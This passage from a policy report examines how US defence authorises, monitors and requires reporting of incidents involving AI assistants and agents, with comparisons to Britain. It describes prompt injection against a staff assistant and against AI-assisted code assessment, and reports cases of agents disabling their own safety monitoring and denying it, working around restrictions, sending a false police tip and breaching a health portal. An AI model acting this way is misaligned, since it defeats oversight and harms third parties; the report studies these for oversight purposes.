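If the headquarters runs its own copy of the model, the weights change only when an administrator replaces the file, but if a company hosts the model, the system owner depends on that company to announce a new version. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire it. New weights need the fullest retest because every answer may differ. The retest needs new attacks as well as old ones, since the supplier may have trained the new version to resist the specific attacks used before.

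Users of a shared platform have even less control. An award-writing agent built on GenAI.mil in the spring may be running on a different model by the autumn, and DoD does not appear to have said publicly whether it warns people who build agents about such changes.

The owner can see every change to the system prompt if few people may edit it and each edit leaves a record. However, a prompt is usually adjusted to one model's behaviour, so the owner has to retest it when the weights change, even if the prompt stays the same.

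Filters tend to loosen over time because users complain about blocked answers but not about home addresses that the filter misses. If the authorising official accepted a filter that misses 10 per cent of addresses, a new setting that misses 20 per cent carries a different risk from the one accepted.

The document store changes daily, and nobody can retest the assistant after every upload, so the owner can watch for new kinds of document instead. A new week's staff papers resemble those used in testing, but a folder of medical board reports could mean the system needs a higher security rating.

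New permissions, such as the ability to send mail, are the easiest change to notice and usually the most dangerous. But the assistant can also gain a permission through a change made outside the authorisation boundary. If the mail system's owner adds a forwarding function to the connector, the assistant may be able to send mail even though nobody at the headquarters changed it. The interconnection agreement should require the owner to give notice of such updates.

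Small changes can also add up. Suppose the headquarters accepts any change that raises the rate of wrong summaries by less than one percentage point. Five changes that each add 0.9 points would take the rate from 5 to 9.5 per cent without breaking the rule. The owner should therefore compare each new configuration with the one the official approved, not with the previous one.

### What DoD expects owners to monitor

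Monitoring is compulsory under Instruction 8510.01. The Department of Defense adds advice for AI in the Tailoring Guide, where it calls monitoring a system's performance and continuing security "of utmost importance". The main expectations are these:

- The team scans for vulnerabilities and checks the code whenever it adds a model to a system.
- The cybersecurity team reviews the security controls at least once a year.
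- Monitoring looks for departures from the behaviour the model learned in training, for floods of junk data, and for queries meant to make monitoring more expensive.
- The team decides before the system enters service what would trigger retraining.
- The organisation checks its suppliers again when they release updated functions.

An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system. This might be reasonable for a translation model on a tablet with no network connection. The official must record and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones and in a formal exception to policy.

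If a commercial supplier releases three versions of a model a year, the annual review may examine the third when nobody has reviewed the first two. The scans happen sooner after a change, but they check only the files and the surrounding code. Of the five expectations, only the search for departures from trained behaviour concerns what the model writes. DoD leaves the frequency of performance checks and the acceptable limits to be set later.

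DoD runs a catalogue of testing tools that includes some for checking AI while it operates, although these do not replace ordinary scanners. It also says teams can package a model in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and return to the earlier version if the new one performs badly. A headquarters that holds the model's weights can do this, but with a hosted model the owner can go back only if the supplier still offers the old version.

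### Continuous ATO

For conventional software, DoD addresses out-of-date evidence with the continuous ATO, an authorisation kept in force by constant monitoring instead of periodic review. Obtaining one requires three competencies. The system's team must monitor the security controls continuously and be able to carry out active cyber defence, which means responding to attacks as they happen. It must also use an approved DevSecOps design, a requirement from DoD's 2022 memorandum on continuous ATOs. In DevSecOps, developers, security staff and operators work through one automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases software.

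Continuous authorisation suits frequent updates. When a programmer changes the program that assembles an AI assistant's input, an automated pipeline can run hundreds of tests and block the release if one fails. The authorising official has already approved the pipeline and the people who run it, so does not have to sign off each new version. The Department of Defense listed wider use of continuous authorisation among the tasks in its software plan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

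A commercial model fits a continuous ATO less well because the supplier trained the weights outside any DoD pipeline. The headquarters can still treat each new version as an incoming component and have the pipeline test it before release. Those tests would have to cover the wrong names, the missing objections and new attacks, and someone would have to set the failure rates that block a release. Without such tests, each new model would be released under the continuous ATO just because its scans were clean.

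DoD recognised in the Tailoring Guide that AI needed its own criteria for a continuous ATO and assigned its chief information officer and the CDAO to develop them. In mid-2026 the DoD CIO library still listed evaluation criteria only for DevSecOps.

The September 2026 software instruction extends the approach but does not fill this gap. The Department of War requires its software platforms to share machine-readable evidence "sufficient to support continuous authorization", and tells authorising officials to accept it in place of repeat assessments. The instruction's examples are bills of materials, build records, security scans and data on whether the system is running properly, none of which measures a model's answers. Its rule on monitoring AI performance benchmarks could supply the missing evidence if the department applies it to assistants as well as to software development. The instruction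 also keeps periodic cyber tests by independent government testers, because automated checks provide only part of the evidence.

### The new construct

On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), which would make this kind of monitoring normal for every system. The department said the RMF relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and promised to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with continuous ones. The table shows how the CSRMC's five phases would apply to the staff assistant, following the Department of Defense chart.

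| Phase | RMF steps | What would happen to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | The owner, engineers and cyber defence provider choose the requirements |
| Build | Implement | The team builds the assistant and starts to feed data to the monitoring system |
| Test | Assess | The team runs automated tests and fixes flaws, with a penetration test if the risk is high |
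| Onboard | Authorise | The cyber defence provider reviews the risk and takes on all or part of the system |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff watch dashboards and alerts, and may disconnect the assistant |

The main change is in the role of the cyber defence provider, the organisation that monitors a system's network. Under the chart, the provider joins at the design stage, checks the most important controls before the system goes live, and has a watch officer who can decide to disconnect a system at high risk. Disconnection is much faster than asking an authorising official to revoke an ATO, though the chart does not show how the two decisions relate.

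Ten tenets accompany the phases:

1. automation
2. critical controls
3. continuous monitoring, control and ATO
4. DevSecOps
5. cyber survivability
6. training
7. enterprise services and inheritance
8. operationalisation
9. reciprocity
10. cybersecurity assessments

The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* defines each tenet in a sentence. Several, such as inheritance and reciprocity, are existing RMF practices given more emphasis. Cyber survivability means a system can keep working under attack, and operationalisation covers active detection and response. Critical controls are the ones that matter most to security, and concentrating on them could save a lot of work. But DoD does not name these controls or mention AI models in its announcement, chart or list of tenets. If the critical controls turn out to be mostly about accounts, encryption and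 patches, the assistant's dashboard could show no problems while its summaries get worse.

### Whether the new process has replaced the old one

The old process was still legally in force in late 2026. In early September, the Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still showed Instruction 8510.01 with its original date of 19 July 2022 and no amendment. The department does not appear to have reissued it since.

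At the launch, MeriTalk reported that the new construct "replaces the previous RMF", but officials later described the change as still to come. In May 2026 DoD's chief information security officer, Aaron Bishop, said he hated the current RMF process and promised reform over the following months (GovCon Wire, *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says*, 2026). In June the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department was "already moving out on overhauling" both the RMF and the ATO process (GovCIO, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*).

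AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* reports that industry experts liked the CSRMC's vision but wanted more detail for engineers and operators. Other documents have supplied some of that detail. The September software instruction prescribes machine-readable evidence, and a July memorandum sets minimum requirements for cyber defence providers. DoD has not published how many systems have gone through the CSRMC's five phases.

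Real-time visibility also seems some way off. On 2 December 2026 Ryan McArthur, a senior official in the chief information officer's organisation, complained that he could not make decisions on "three-month-old Excel sheets". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* reports that he wanted to simplify DoD's systems before automating more because, he said, "I can't automate chaos". He was talking about basic information such as which devices and accounts exist. An owner seeking an ATO for the staff assistant in December 2026 should therefore plan for the RMF's seven steps, with as much automated monitoring as the headquarters can manage.

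### What continuous monitoring misses

Bishop complained that the RMF's documents are wrong within six months, and monitoring does deal with that. Every few minutes, a program can compare the assistant's model version, system prompt, filter settings and permissions with the approved list and report any difference. For changes inside the boundary, this is much better than an annual review.

It is harder to tell whether a change has made the answers worse. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that cyber defence providers must watch for "anomalous, suspicious or malicious activity". If an intruder uses a stolen password to download 4,000 staff papers in an hour, a competent provider should notice the unusual volume. But if a planted instruction makes the assistant leave an objection out of a summary, the logs show an ordinary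 exchange in which a colonel asked a question, the search program fetched six papers and the model returned 180 words. A new model version that tends to drop objections would produce the same kind of record.

Monitoring is more useful for agents, because actions leave clearer traces than omissions. If the mail agent usually sends 20 messages a day, it is easy to write an alert that triggers when it sends 400. But a single message with an attachment, sent from a valid account to the wrong person, may look like normal work.

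A person or a program has to read a system's answers to detect bad ones. If the owner checks 200 summaries a month and about 5 per cent are normally wrong, they will usually find around 10 errors. An alarm set at 16 or more errors would go off by chance in about 4 per cent of months. If the true error rate doubled to 10 per cent, the alarm would detect the change in the first month about 86 per cent of the time, but if the rate rose only to 8 per cent, it would do so little more than half the time. Even when the alarm goes off in the first month, staff will already have relied on a month of worse summaries.

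The owner can get faster warning by running a stored set of questions every night and comparing the answers with known correct ones. This could reveal that a supplier had changed a hosted model without notice, which no log at the headquarters would show. It would not reveal a planted instruction in one colonel's mailbox, because the stored questions do not draw on that mail. A second model could compare every summary with its sources, but it would also make mistakes, and an attacker could try to plant instructions for it too because it reads the same documents.

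Bishop told the same audience that a tool that is "80 percent right" is not good enough for warfighters. Network sensors cannot measure whether an assistant is 80 or 95 per cent right. Continuous monitoring can therefore keep an ATO valid for the host system, but keeping it valid for the model also requires continuous testing of the model's answers. This testing takes staff time, and the authorising official should settle who will do it before signing, perhaps as a condition of the ATO.

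### AI that drafts the paperwork

Each model change also means revising the security plan, test records and component list. DoD is testing AI agents on some of this work in a pilot that Cameron Stanley described on 30 June. According to Edwards, one of Stanley's arguments was that an ATO can take so long that a model is out of date before anyone uses it.

In the Army's Project Gatekeeper trial, companies that want to sell software to the Army connect to its automated pipelines and use commercial AI models to analyse their own code. The pipelines scan the code, apply security checks and produce documents for the ATO package. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said that authorising officials would still make the final risk decision, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*.

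There is a good case for automating work on the security package. Much of the package describes the system, such as which library versions are installed and which accounts exist, and a program can gather these details more accurately than a tired engineer. If producing the package takes an hour instead of a month, the owner can produce a new one after every model change. A language model may also find flaws in code that a conventional scanner misses, because it can take account of what the code is meant to do as well as match known patterns.

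A clear, complete security plan may stop being a sign of a well-run system, and officials may approve more packages while understanding each one less. Companies also supply their own access to the AI models that Gatekeeper uses, so a company may have some choice over which model examines its product, and would have little reason to pick the most critical one. A dishonest developer could also put a comment in the code telling the model to report no problems, which would be prompt injection against the assessment itself.

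DoD can manage these risks if it keeps the drafting separate from the evidence. The conventional scans in Gatekeeper's pipelines do not follow instructions hidden in comments, and the Army could rerun a sample of the AI analysis with a model it chooses. For the staff assistant, AI could update the inventory, the diagrams and the record of changes, but every statement that a control works would need a link to a test result that the drafting model did not write. When a new version of the language model arrives, the drafting tool may update the whole package overnight. The assessor should check the test dates first, because the tool can put the new version's name on a test report even if nobody has rerun the tests.

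## Reporting unexpected model behaviour

Unexpected model behaviour is any output or action outside what the operator intended or approved, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, an AI staff assistant might give a colonel a summary that includes a decision nobody made. Whether anyone outside the headquarters hears about such an error depends largely on whether it counts as a cyber incident. DoD designed its reporting rules for attacks on networks, so they cover only part of this behaviour. Two proposals in Congress would cover much more.

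### The channel for cyber incidents

In 2012, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, issued a manual on handling cyber incidents. It defines an event as any observable occurrence on a system or network, and an incident as an event that harms or could harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Staff sort both into ten categories, and the right-hand column below applies these to the staff assistant.

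| Category | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training and exercises | A DoD red team attacks the assistant |
| 1 | Root-level intrusion | An outsider takes over the server as its administrator |
| 2 | User-level intrusion | An outsider reads staff papers with a stolen password |
| 3 | Unsuccessful attempt | An outsider tries to log in and fails |
| 4 | Denial of service | Junk queries stop staff from using the assistant |
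| 5 | Non-compliance | An administrator leaves out a security update |
| 6 | Reconnaissance | An outsider probes the web page for weaknesses |
| 7 | Malicious logic | Somebody installs a model file that contains a virus |
| 8 | Investigating | Analysts do not yet know what caused an odd log entry |
| 9 | Explained anomaly | The odd log entry came from a malfunction |

Categories 1, 2, 4 and 7 are incidents, and most of the rest are events. None of the ten categories describes a model that writes something false with no attacker involved. The closest is Category 9, which covers malfunctions and false alarms and in effect closes the case. That works for a conventional system, because the help desk repairs the fault. But when a language model malfunctions, other organisations may need to hear about it, since their systems may use the same model.

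Cyber defence providers do much of the sorting. DoD Manual 8530.01 contains the standards they must meet for certification, and a memorandum of 28 July 2026 sets the minimum. Edwards reports that a provider has at most 72 hours to triage an incident (establish what happened and how serious it is) and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command, which defends DoD's networks. Providers must also work with DoD's Cyber Crime Center, and with law enforcement and counterintelligence when a compromised system needs forensic examination. The memorandum took effect immediately and expires after two years.

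The memorandum names AI systems among those that must have a provider, whatever their network, connectivity or mission. An authorising official can neither waive this requirement nor accept the risk of going without a provider. An official who uses the Tailoring Guide's option not to monitor an AI system would therefore still need a provider for it.

The deadlines allow more delay than they appear to. Suppose the headquarters' mail agent sends the exercise plan to a stranger at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and a major notices at noon on Thursday and tells the provider. Triage can last until noon on Sunday. If the 24 hours start when triage ends, Cyber Command may not learn of the leak until noon the following Monday, a week after it happened, without anyone missing a deadline. If the major had not noticed, the clock might never have started, because the agent used a valid account and had permission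 to send mail.

### What users have to report

The duty to report starts with the user. DoD's cybersecurity instruction, 8500.01, requires authorised users to report cybersecurity events, threats and vulnerabilities immediately to the system's security officer, or to the security manager if there is no such officer. The instruction gives a data spill as an example, so a marine who pastes a Secret paragraph into an unclassified chatbot clearly has to report it to that officer or manager.

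DoD does not appear to have published a rule that requires users of GenAI.mil to report false answers, such as an invented paragraph, or that names an office to receive such reports. Under the "unbiased AI" contract clauses of October 2026, a supplier may have to provide a way to report bad outputs, but these reports could reach the supplier without reaching the authorising official.

Most people who get a bad answer will probably just ask again. Because the model's output varies, the second answer may well be right, and the user will then conclude that nothing much was wrong. To reproduce the error, an assessor has to repeat the same question, perhaps many times, on the same configuration.

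A useful report has to include the exact question, the passages the search program retrieved, the full answer, the model version and the system prompt. Few users could collect all this. The owner of the staff assistant could add a button beside each answer that saves this information and sends it to the security officer, who would decide whether the report belonged in the cyber channel. The authorising official could require the button and someone to read the reports as a condition of the ATO.

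### The House reporting programme

The U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme was section 1501 in the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft and became section 1502 in the version the committee sent to the full House on 15 June. The definitions below come from the later version.

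A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its authorised parameters or its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test environment;
- fails to respond when an operator orders it to disengage;
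- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm;
- operates in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy".

None of these conditions requires an attacker, and near misses count. The May draft had four conditions. By June the committee had added failure to disengage and concerns about control, and had widened the condition on approved limits to include "authorized parameters". These additions fit agents better than chat interfaces, which do little that would need to be disengaged.

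People would also have to report any "covered AI vulnerability", meaning an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise a system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised or unintended behaviour. A model that often invents facts would seem to have such a vulnerability even if the inventions have not yet caused harm.

The Secretary of Defense would designate one official to receive the reports, look for patterns and send out alerts. The bill requires "prompt" reporting but sets no number of hours. The official would put each report into one of three levels:

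| Level | What follows |
|---|---|
| Local | The bill prescribes nothing further |
| Programme | The official coordinates any response, such as repairs, retesting or limits on use |
| Department-wide | The same, plus a written corrective plan and a check that its measures are in place before use continues |

The department-wide level could help when many systems share a flawed model, because the designated official would see reports from all of them and could restrict the model's use everywhere. However, someone only has to confirm that the measures in the plan, "if any", have been implemented, not that they work. Nobody can patch prompt injection, so the plan would have to rely on measures such as removing an agent's permission to send mail.

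Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report through a protected process. DoD could not retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly. The Secretary would report to Congress each year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, trends and corrections. The June version added an account of every incident that kills or injures a service member, including the system involved, the assessed cause and any corrective action.

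### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The House programme would cover AI systems within DoD. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to know what happens inside the companies that supply them. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of October 2026, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with DoD AI agreements worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

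These companies would have to tell DoD about:

- their security policies and practices;
- who has access to a model's weights and training;
- suspected material incidents affecting the security, integrity or availability of the technology;
- unauthorised access to data or models, theft and sabotage;
- occasions when a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or behaved in other "concerning" ways.

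Each company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. At least every 90 days, it would also have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology, and that the bill would give DoD the visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand was concerned that DoD was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their different reasons explain why a bill with "insider threat" in its title also covers the models' own behaviour. The unpublished supplier framework under section 1513 would also have to cover incident reporting.

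### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither proposal was law by 5 December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and MeriTalk lists the AI incident programme among its provisions. The official record of the passed bill also refers to section 2224b of the armed forces code, the new section that the programme would create. Floor amendments may have changed the committee's definitions.

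The Senate had been stuck on the defence bill since 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with little time left and Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on a negotiated text was under way. In early December, 12 senators were still asking for provisions on military cooperation with Israel to be removed, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Negotiators could keep the incident programme, rewrite it or drop it.

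The Banks–Gillibrand bill does not appear to have received a vote. It could become law on its own or as part of a larger bill, but it lapses if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Gillibrand's party will then be in the majority, so a second attempt is plausible.

### Four cases

Two of the four cases below are hypothetical, and the other two happened at AI companies in 2026. The table shows how the existing channel and the two proposals would treat each one.

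| Case | Cyber channel | House programme | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a fact in an intelligence summary | No, unless an attacker caused it | Yes, if it caused harm or could have caused significant harm | Probably not |
| A planted instruction makes an agent leak a file | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes | Only if the supplier learns of it |
| An agent weakens its own monitoring | Not at a company; possibly on a DoD system | Not at a company; yes on a DoD system | Yes, if the company judges it material |
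| An agent sends police a false tip | Not at a company; possibly on a DoD system | Not at a company; probably on a DoD system | Only if material, and if the company is covered |

Suppose an assistant summarises 12 reports on a river crossing and adds that the bridge can carry 60-tonne vehicles, which none of the reports mentions. Nobody broke into any system and the original reports are intact, so the cyber reporting channel can only record the error as an explained anomaly.

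Under the House definition, whether an error is reportable depends on the foreseeable harm. If an assistant invents a detail about a bridge and an engineer catches the error before a tank column sets out, it is a reportable near miss, because the foreseeable harm was significant. If the same assistant invents the date of a minor meeting, the harm is too small to qualify. An official looking for patterns in the model's failures would want both reports, because the model made the same kind of mistake each time. The vulnerability definition might cover the meeting date, but only once somebody has seen enough inventions to call them a systemic issue.

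The senators' bill would probably miss both errors. Its list mostly covers security and loss of control, and a company that has delivered its model into a government environment may be unable to see the summaries.

The mail agent that leaks the exercise plan is the easiest case for the existing rules, because an outsider has obtained information without authority. Category 2 fits reasonably well, although nobody stole a password and the agent never exceeded its permissions. The House programme would also cover the leak as a security harm.

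Choosing the response level would be harder. The headquarters sees one file leave one mailbox, which looks like a local matter. But the response should be department-wide if the same message would work on thousands of GenAI.mil agents, which only someone who can compare reports will know. The bill sets no criteria for choosing between the levels.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

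This happened at the company, so DoD's internal channels would not have received a report. OpenAI was one of four developers that signed agreements with DoD in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. The senators' bill would therefore probably cover the company, though the final rules would have to specify whether a ceiling of $200 million counts as a $100 million agreement. Weakening a monitor looks like evasion of a safeguard, which the company would have to report within seven days of finding it material.

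On a DoD system, the same act would satisfy the House conditions on authorised parameters and on control. It is unclear where the act fits in the cyber categories, because Category 5 covers authorised users who expose a system to risk, and the Joint Chiefs did not have a program with its own account in mind. In practice the category matters less than whether anyone reports the act, since the agent has interfered with the records that would have prompted a report. The owner needs at least one log that the agent's account cannot change, and an investigator should not treat the agent's explanation as evidence.

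Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

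The tip was not an intrusion, because a public web form accepts text from anyone. If an agent on a DoD network submitted a similar tip, the provider would see an ordinary connection to a police website, and might treat it as non-compliance if DoD had forbidden the agent to use such sites. Under the House definition, the agent would have gone outside its authorised parameters if someone had written them down, but an agent told only to "help with research" has no clear parameters to exceed.

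The senators' bill might not apply either. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a message in a spam folder is immaterial, and it may no longer hold a qualifying agreement since DoD's supply-chain designation. If DoD excludes a supplier, it would lose its right to hear from that supplier. That loss is minor only if no contractor or other agency still uses the supplier's models.

### Too many reports

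The most common worry about the House programme is its breadth. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, Brown (2026) called the definitions in the May draft "incredibly broad" and pointed out that they cover harms the draft does not define. The committee later made the definitions even broader.

Users ran GenAI.mil's custom agents 1.1 million times in roughly the first five weeks. If one run in 20 contained an error, as in the staff assistant's tests, that would be 55,000 errors. If one error in 100 was serious enough to report, the official would receive 550 reports, or about 16 a day, from one feature of one platform. A small office could read that many but could not investigate them all, and the number would grow with use.

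The three response levels limit this work less than they seem to, because the official has to sort every report before any can go back to a local unit. The vulnerability rule adds more work. Every language model tested so far is open to prompt injection, so the rule, read literally, would require the owner of every DoD system with a language model to report the same weakness.

Duplicate reporting would also create extra work. Reports of the leaked exercise plan would go to Cyber Command through the provider and also to the new official, possibly under a different description. This second reporting channel would fit poorly with another part of the U.S. House bill, which orders a review to remove overlap among DoD's cybersecurity offices. Outside DoD, Representative Moran's U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of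 Commerce.

The official can handle the flood of reports without investigating each one. The bill draws on existing safety programmes, such as those through which pilots report near-collisions. Many of the reports these programmes receive are minor and become useful only when they recur. Nobody needs to investigate one invented bridge capacity, but 40 of them after a model update would be worth an alert. DoD could also accept one standing entry for a weakness that all models share and ask owners to report only changes, such as an attack that gets through a safeguard that had been working.

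A narrower definition would reduce the number of reports. A July bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines an AI "security incident" as an event that materially increases either the risk that an unauthorised party extracts information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or the ability to manipulate the system to subvert its security or that of an adjacent system. This definition is clearer and would probably cover the leak through a planted instruction. But it would not cover the invented bridge capacity or the false tip, and DoD now has no channel for reporting events of those kinds. For a first programme, too many reports seem better than too few, since officials can raise the threshold later but cannot go back and collect reports they never received.

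### Why suppliers may hold back

Brown also expects suppliers to be more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness DoD finds goes into a central file. She noted that the draft did not make clear who has to report, and that its promise to contractors was limited. DoD may not punish a contractor "on the basis of that report alone", but it may still act on the report together with something else.

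This worry has some basis, because DoD recently justified its action against Anthropic partly by what the company might do with its control over training. A supplier that reports its model working around a restriction gives DoD evidence on that point. The good-faith protection might stop DoD from cancelling a contract over the report, but a later supply-chain designation could still cite it along with the company's conduct in negotiations, and lawyers will advise suppliers with that risk in mind.

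Suppliers already disclose a fair amount without any legal duty to DoD. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, and Anthropic had published its own report on Claude. Large developers can evidently tolerate disclosure. However, these companies chose what to publish and when, and most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June.

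The $100 million threshold meets part of the objection, since it spares small firms that could not afford a reporting staff. But it leaves a gap when a small firm builds an agent on a large developer's model and sells it to the headquarters for, say, $2 million. If the agent misbehaves because of how the small firm connected it to the mail system, the large developer may never know, and the small firm has no duty to report under the senators' bill. The House programme would fill this gap if DoD applied the duty to report to contractors, which the House bill leaves to the Secretary. The House bill expressly gives subcontractors a protected way to report but does not itself require them to do so.

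The House programme could reduce the fear of punishment by keeping reports away from the people who award contracts, or by removing names before it circulates lessons. The bill requires procedures to protect proprietary information, but it does not promise anonymity, and it lists procurement among the decisions the reports are meant to inform. DoD would have to decide how much of each report its buyers may see. My guess is that general patterns are enough for most purchases, but an official about to approve an agent for a general's mailbox would reasonably want the details of any report about its supplier.

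### Who decides what is material

Both proposals rely on words such as "material" and "significant", which someone has to apply to each event. In the House programme, a local user or security officer with no stake in the model's reputation would often do this, whereas under the senators' bill the supplier would.

The seven-day deadline for reporting worrying model behaviour starts when the company discovers that the issue is material, so a company that spends two months deciding whether it is material still has seven days to report it. The 72-hour deadline for national security incidents is firmer because it starts when the company discovers the incident. The US stock market regulator faced the same difficulty in its 2023 rule on cyber attacks, which gives listed companies four business days to disclose an attack once they judge it material but requires them to make that judgement without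 unreasonable delay. DoD could copy this requirement when it writes its rules.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid. A list written in 2020 would not have included an agent that submits tips to the police, and a closed list written now would miss new behaviours that appear by 2028. Published examples would help more than tighter wording. DoD could state, for instance, that any change an agent makes to its own monitoring is material whatever the result, while a single wrong name in a summary is not.

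### The delay after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

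The delay was between nine weeks and four months, depending on the dates within each month. A seven-day deadline would have shortened it greatly if OpenAI knew of the breach in June and recognised its importance, but very little if the company found out only in September. The 90-day certification would not have helped much in either case, since one covering a June event could have been due as late as September.

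The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay after Claude's false tip "unacceptable", objecting to the time taken to detect the tip as well as to report it. A legal deadline shortens only the time taken to report. To detect such incidents sooner, a company has to review what its agents do on outside websites while the records are fresh. The senators' bill might encourage such reviews indirectly, because a company cannot certify every 90 days that its information is complete without checking.

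From what is public, neither the senators' bill nor the House programme would have required anyone to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, although it owned the portal and was the only party able to check what the agent had seen. The senators' bill would have required OpenAI to notify the Pentagon. The House programme would not have required anyone to report the breach, because the agent was not a DoD system.

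## British, Australian and NATO approaches

The American process requires an official to sign off on a system before it enters service. Britain has dropped that step for new military projects, Australia has kept it, and NATO leaves the decision to a board. For the headquarters with the staff assistant, these approaches would differ in who accepts the risk, what they approve, how the team tests the model and who hears about its mistakes.

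### Britain's move to Secure by Design

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) used to accredit its systems, meaning that the government signed off their security. It stopped accrediting new projects when it launched Secure by Design on 28 July 2023, according to its supplier page *Defence security and assurance services*. Programmes must now continuously assess and assure their own cyber risk. MOD's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) applies this approach to networks, applications, services and weapons from first definition to disposal, so it would cover the staff assistant.

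Mark Parkin, quoted in an article from the engine maker Rolls-Royce, said suppliers largely saw accreditation as "a risk transfer exercise". Once the government had signed, suppliers had little incentive to improve security, and teams risked adding security only after finishing the product.

MOD did keep an outside check on projects. In *Secure by Design* (2023), Defence Digital, MOD's digital organisation, announced a "second line" function to assess projects independently, and called cyber security a "licence to operate" item that programmes may not trade away. But MOD's supplier page offers these assessments only for "selected projects", so an assistant for 300 people might never be assessed. MOD's public descriptions also do not make clear whether the assessors can stop a project. Defence Digital's *Secure by Design* (2025) describes the expert team as "trusted advisors", which suggests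 that they usually cannot.

### Joint Service Publication 936

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has a separate directive for AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the compulsory rules. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the current edition, although MOD promised a review at least every two years. Part 2, the guidance, is not public. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, reinforces the need for teams to manage AI risks continuously.

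Teams rate each use of AI, not each model or server, for "ethical risk" on a five-step scale from minor to critical. The rating covers the risk that remains once safeguards are working. Minor and moderate risks are handled within the organisation concerned, such as one of the armed services. Major risks go to a department-level body such as the investment approvals committee, and the most serious go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. For major risks and above, MOD recommends that the team record why it chose AI over existing technology.

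Reliability is one of MOD's five ethical principles, so teams must set performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with more confidence required where failure would do more harm. The approval would therefore cover the assistant's error rate of one summary in twenty, whereas DoD's authorising officials are not responsible for model performance.

This only helps if the assistant falls under the directive. MOD includes language models used for human resources work and AI in decision-support tools. It excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when their output carries little risk, and leaves users responsible for checking that output. An assistant that polishes letters would be exempt. A team in a hurry has a reason to call an assistant an office tool even if a colonel relies on its summaries, in which case it should not be exempt. MOD does not appear to have published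 separate rules for generative AI.

MOD's testing rules suit changing models fairly well. After an update, the team must test both old and new behaviours, in case the model has lost an ability. It must also show that the model behaves safely on inputs outside its intended use, and monitor performance in service. MOD leaves each project to set its own failure rates.

Some requirements look impossible for a commercial language model to meet. MOD requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, which few suppliers would disclose in full. MOD concedes that much of the directive is an "ideal end state" and lets teams tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A gap in the training records would probably become an accepted risk, much as it would in the United States.

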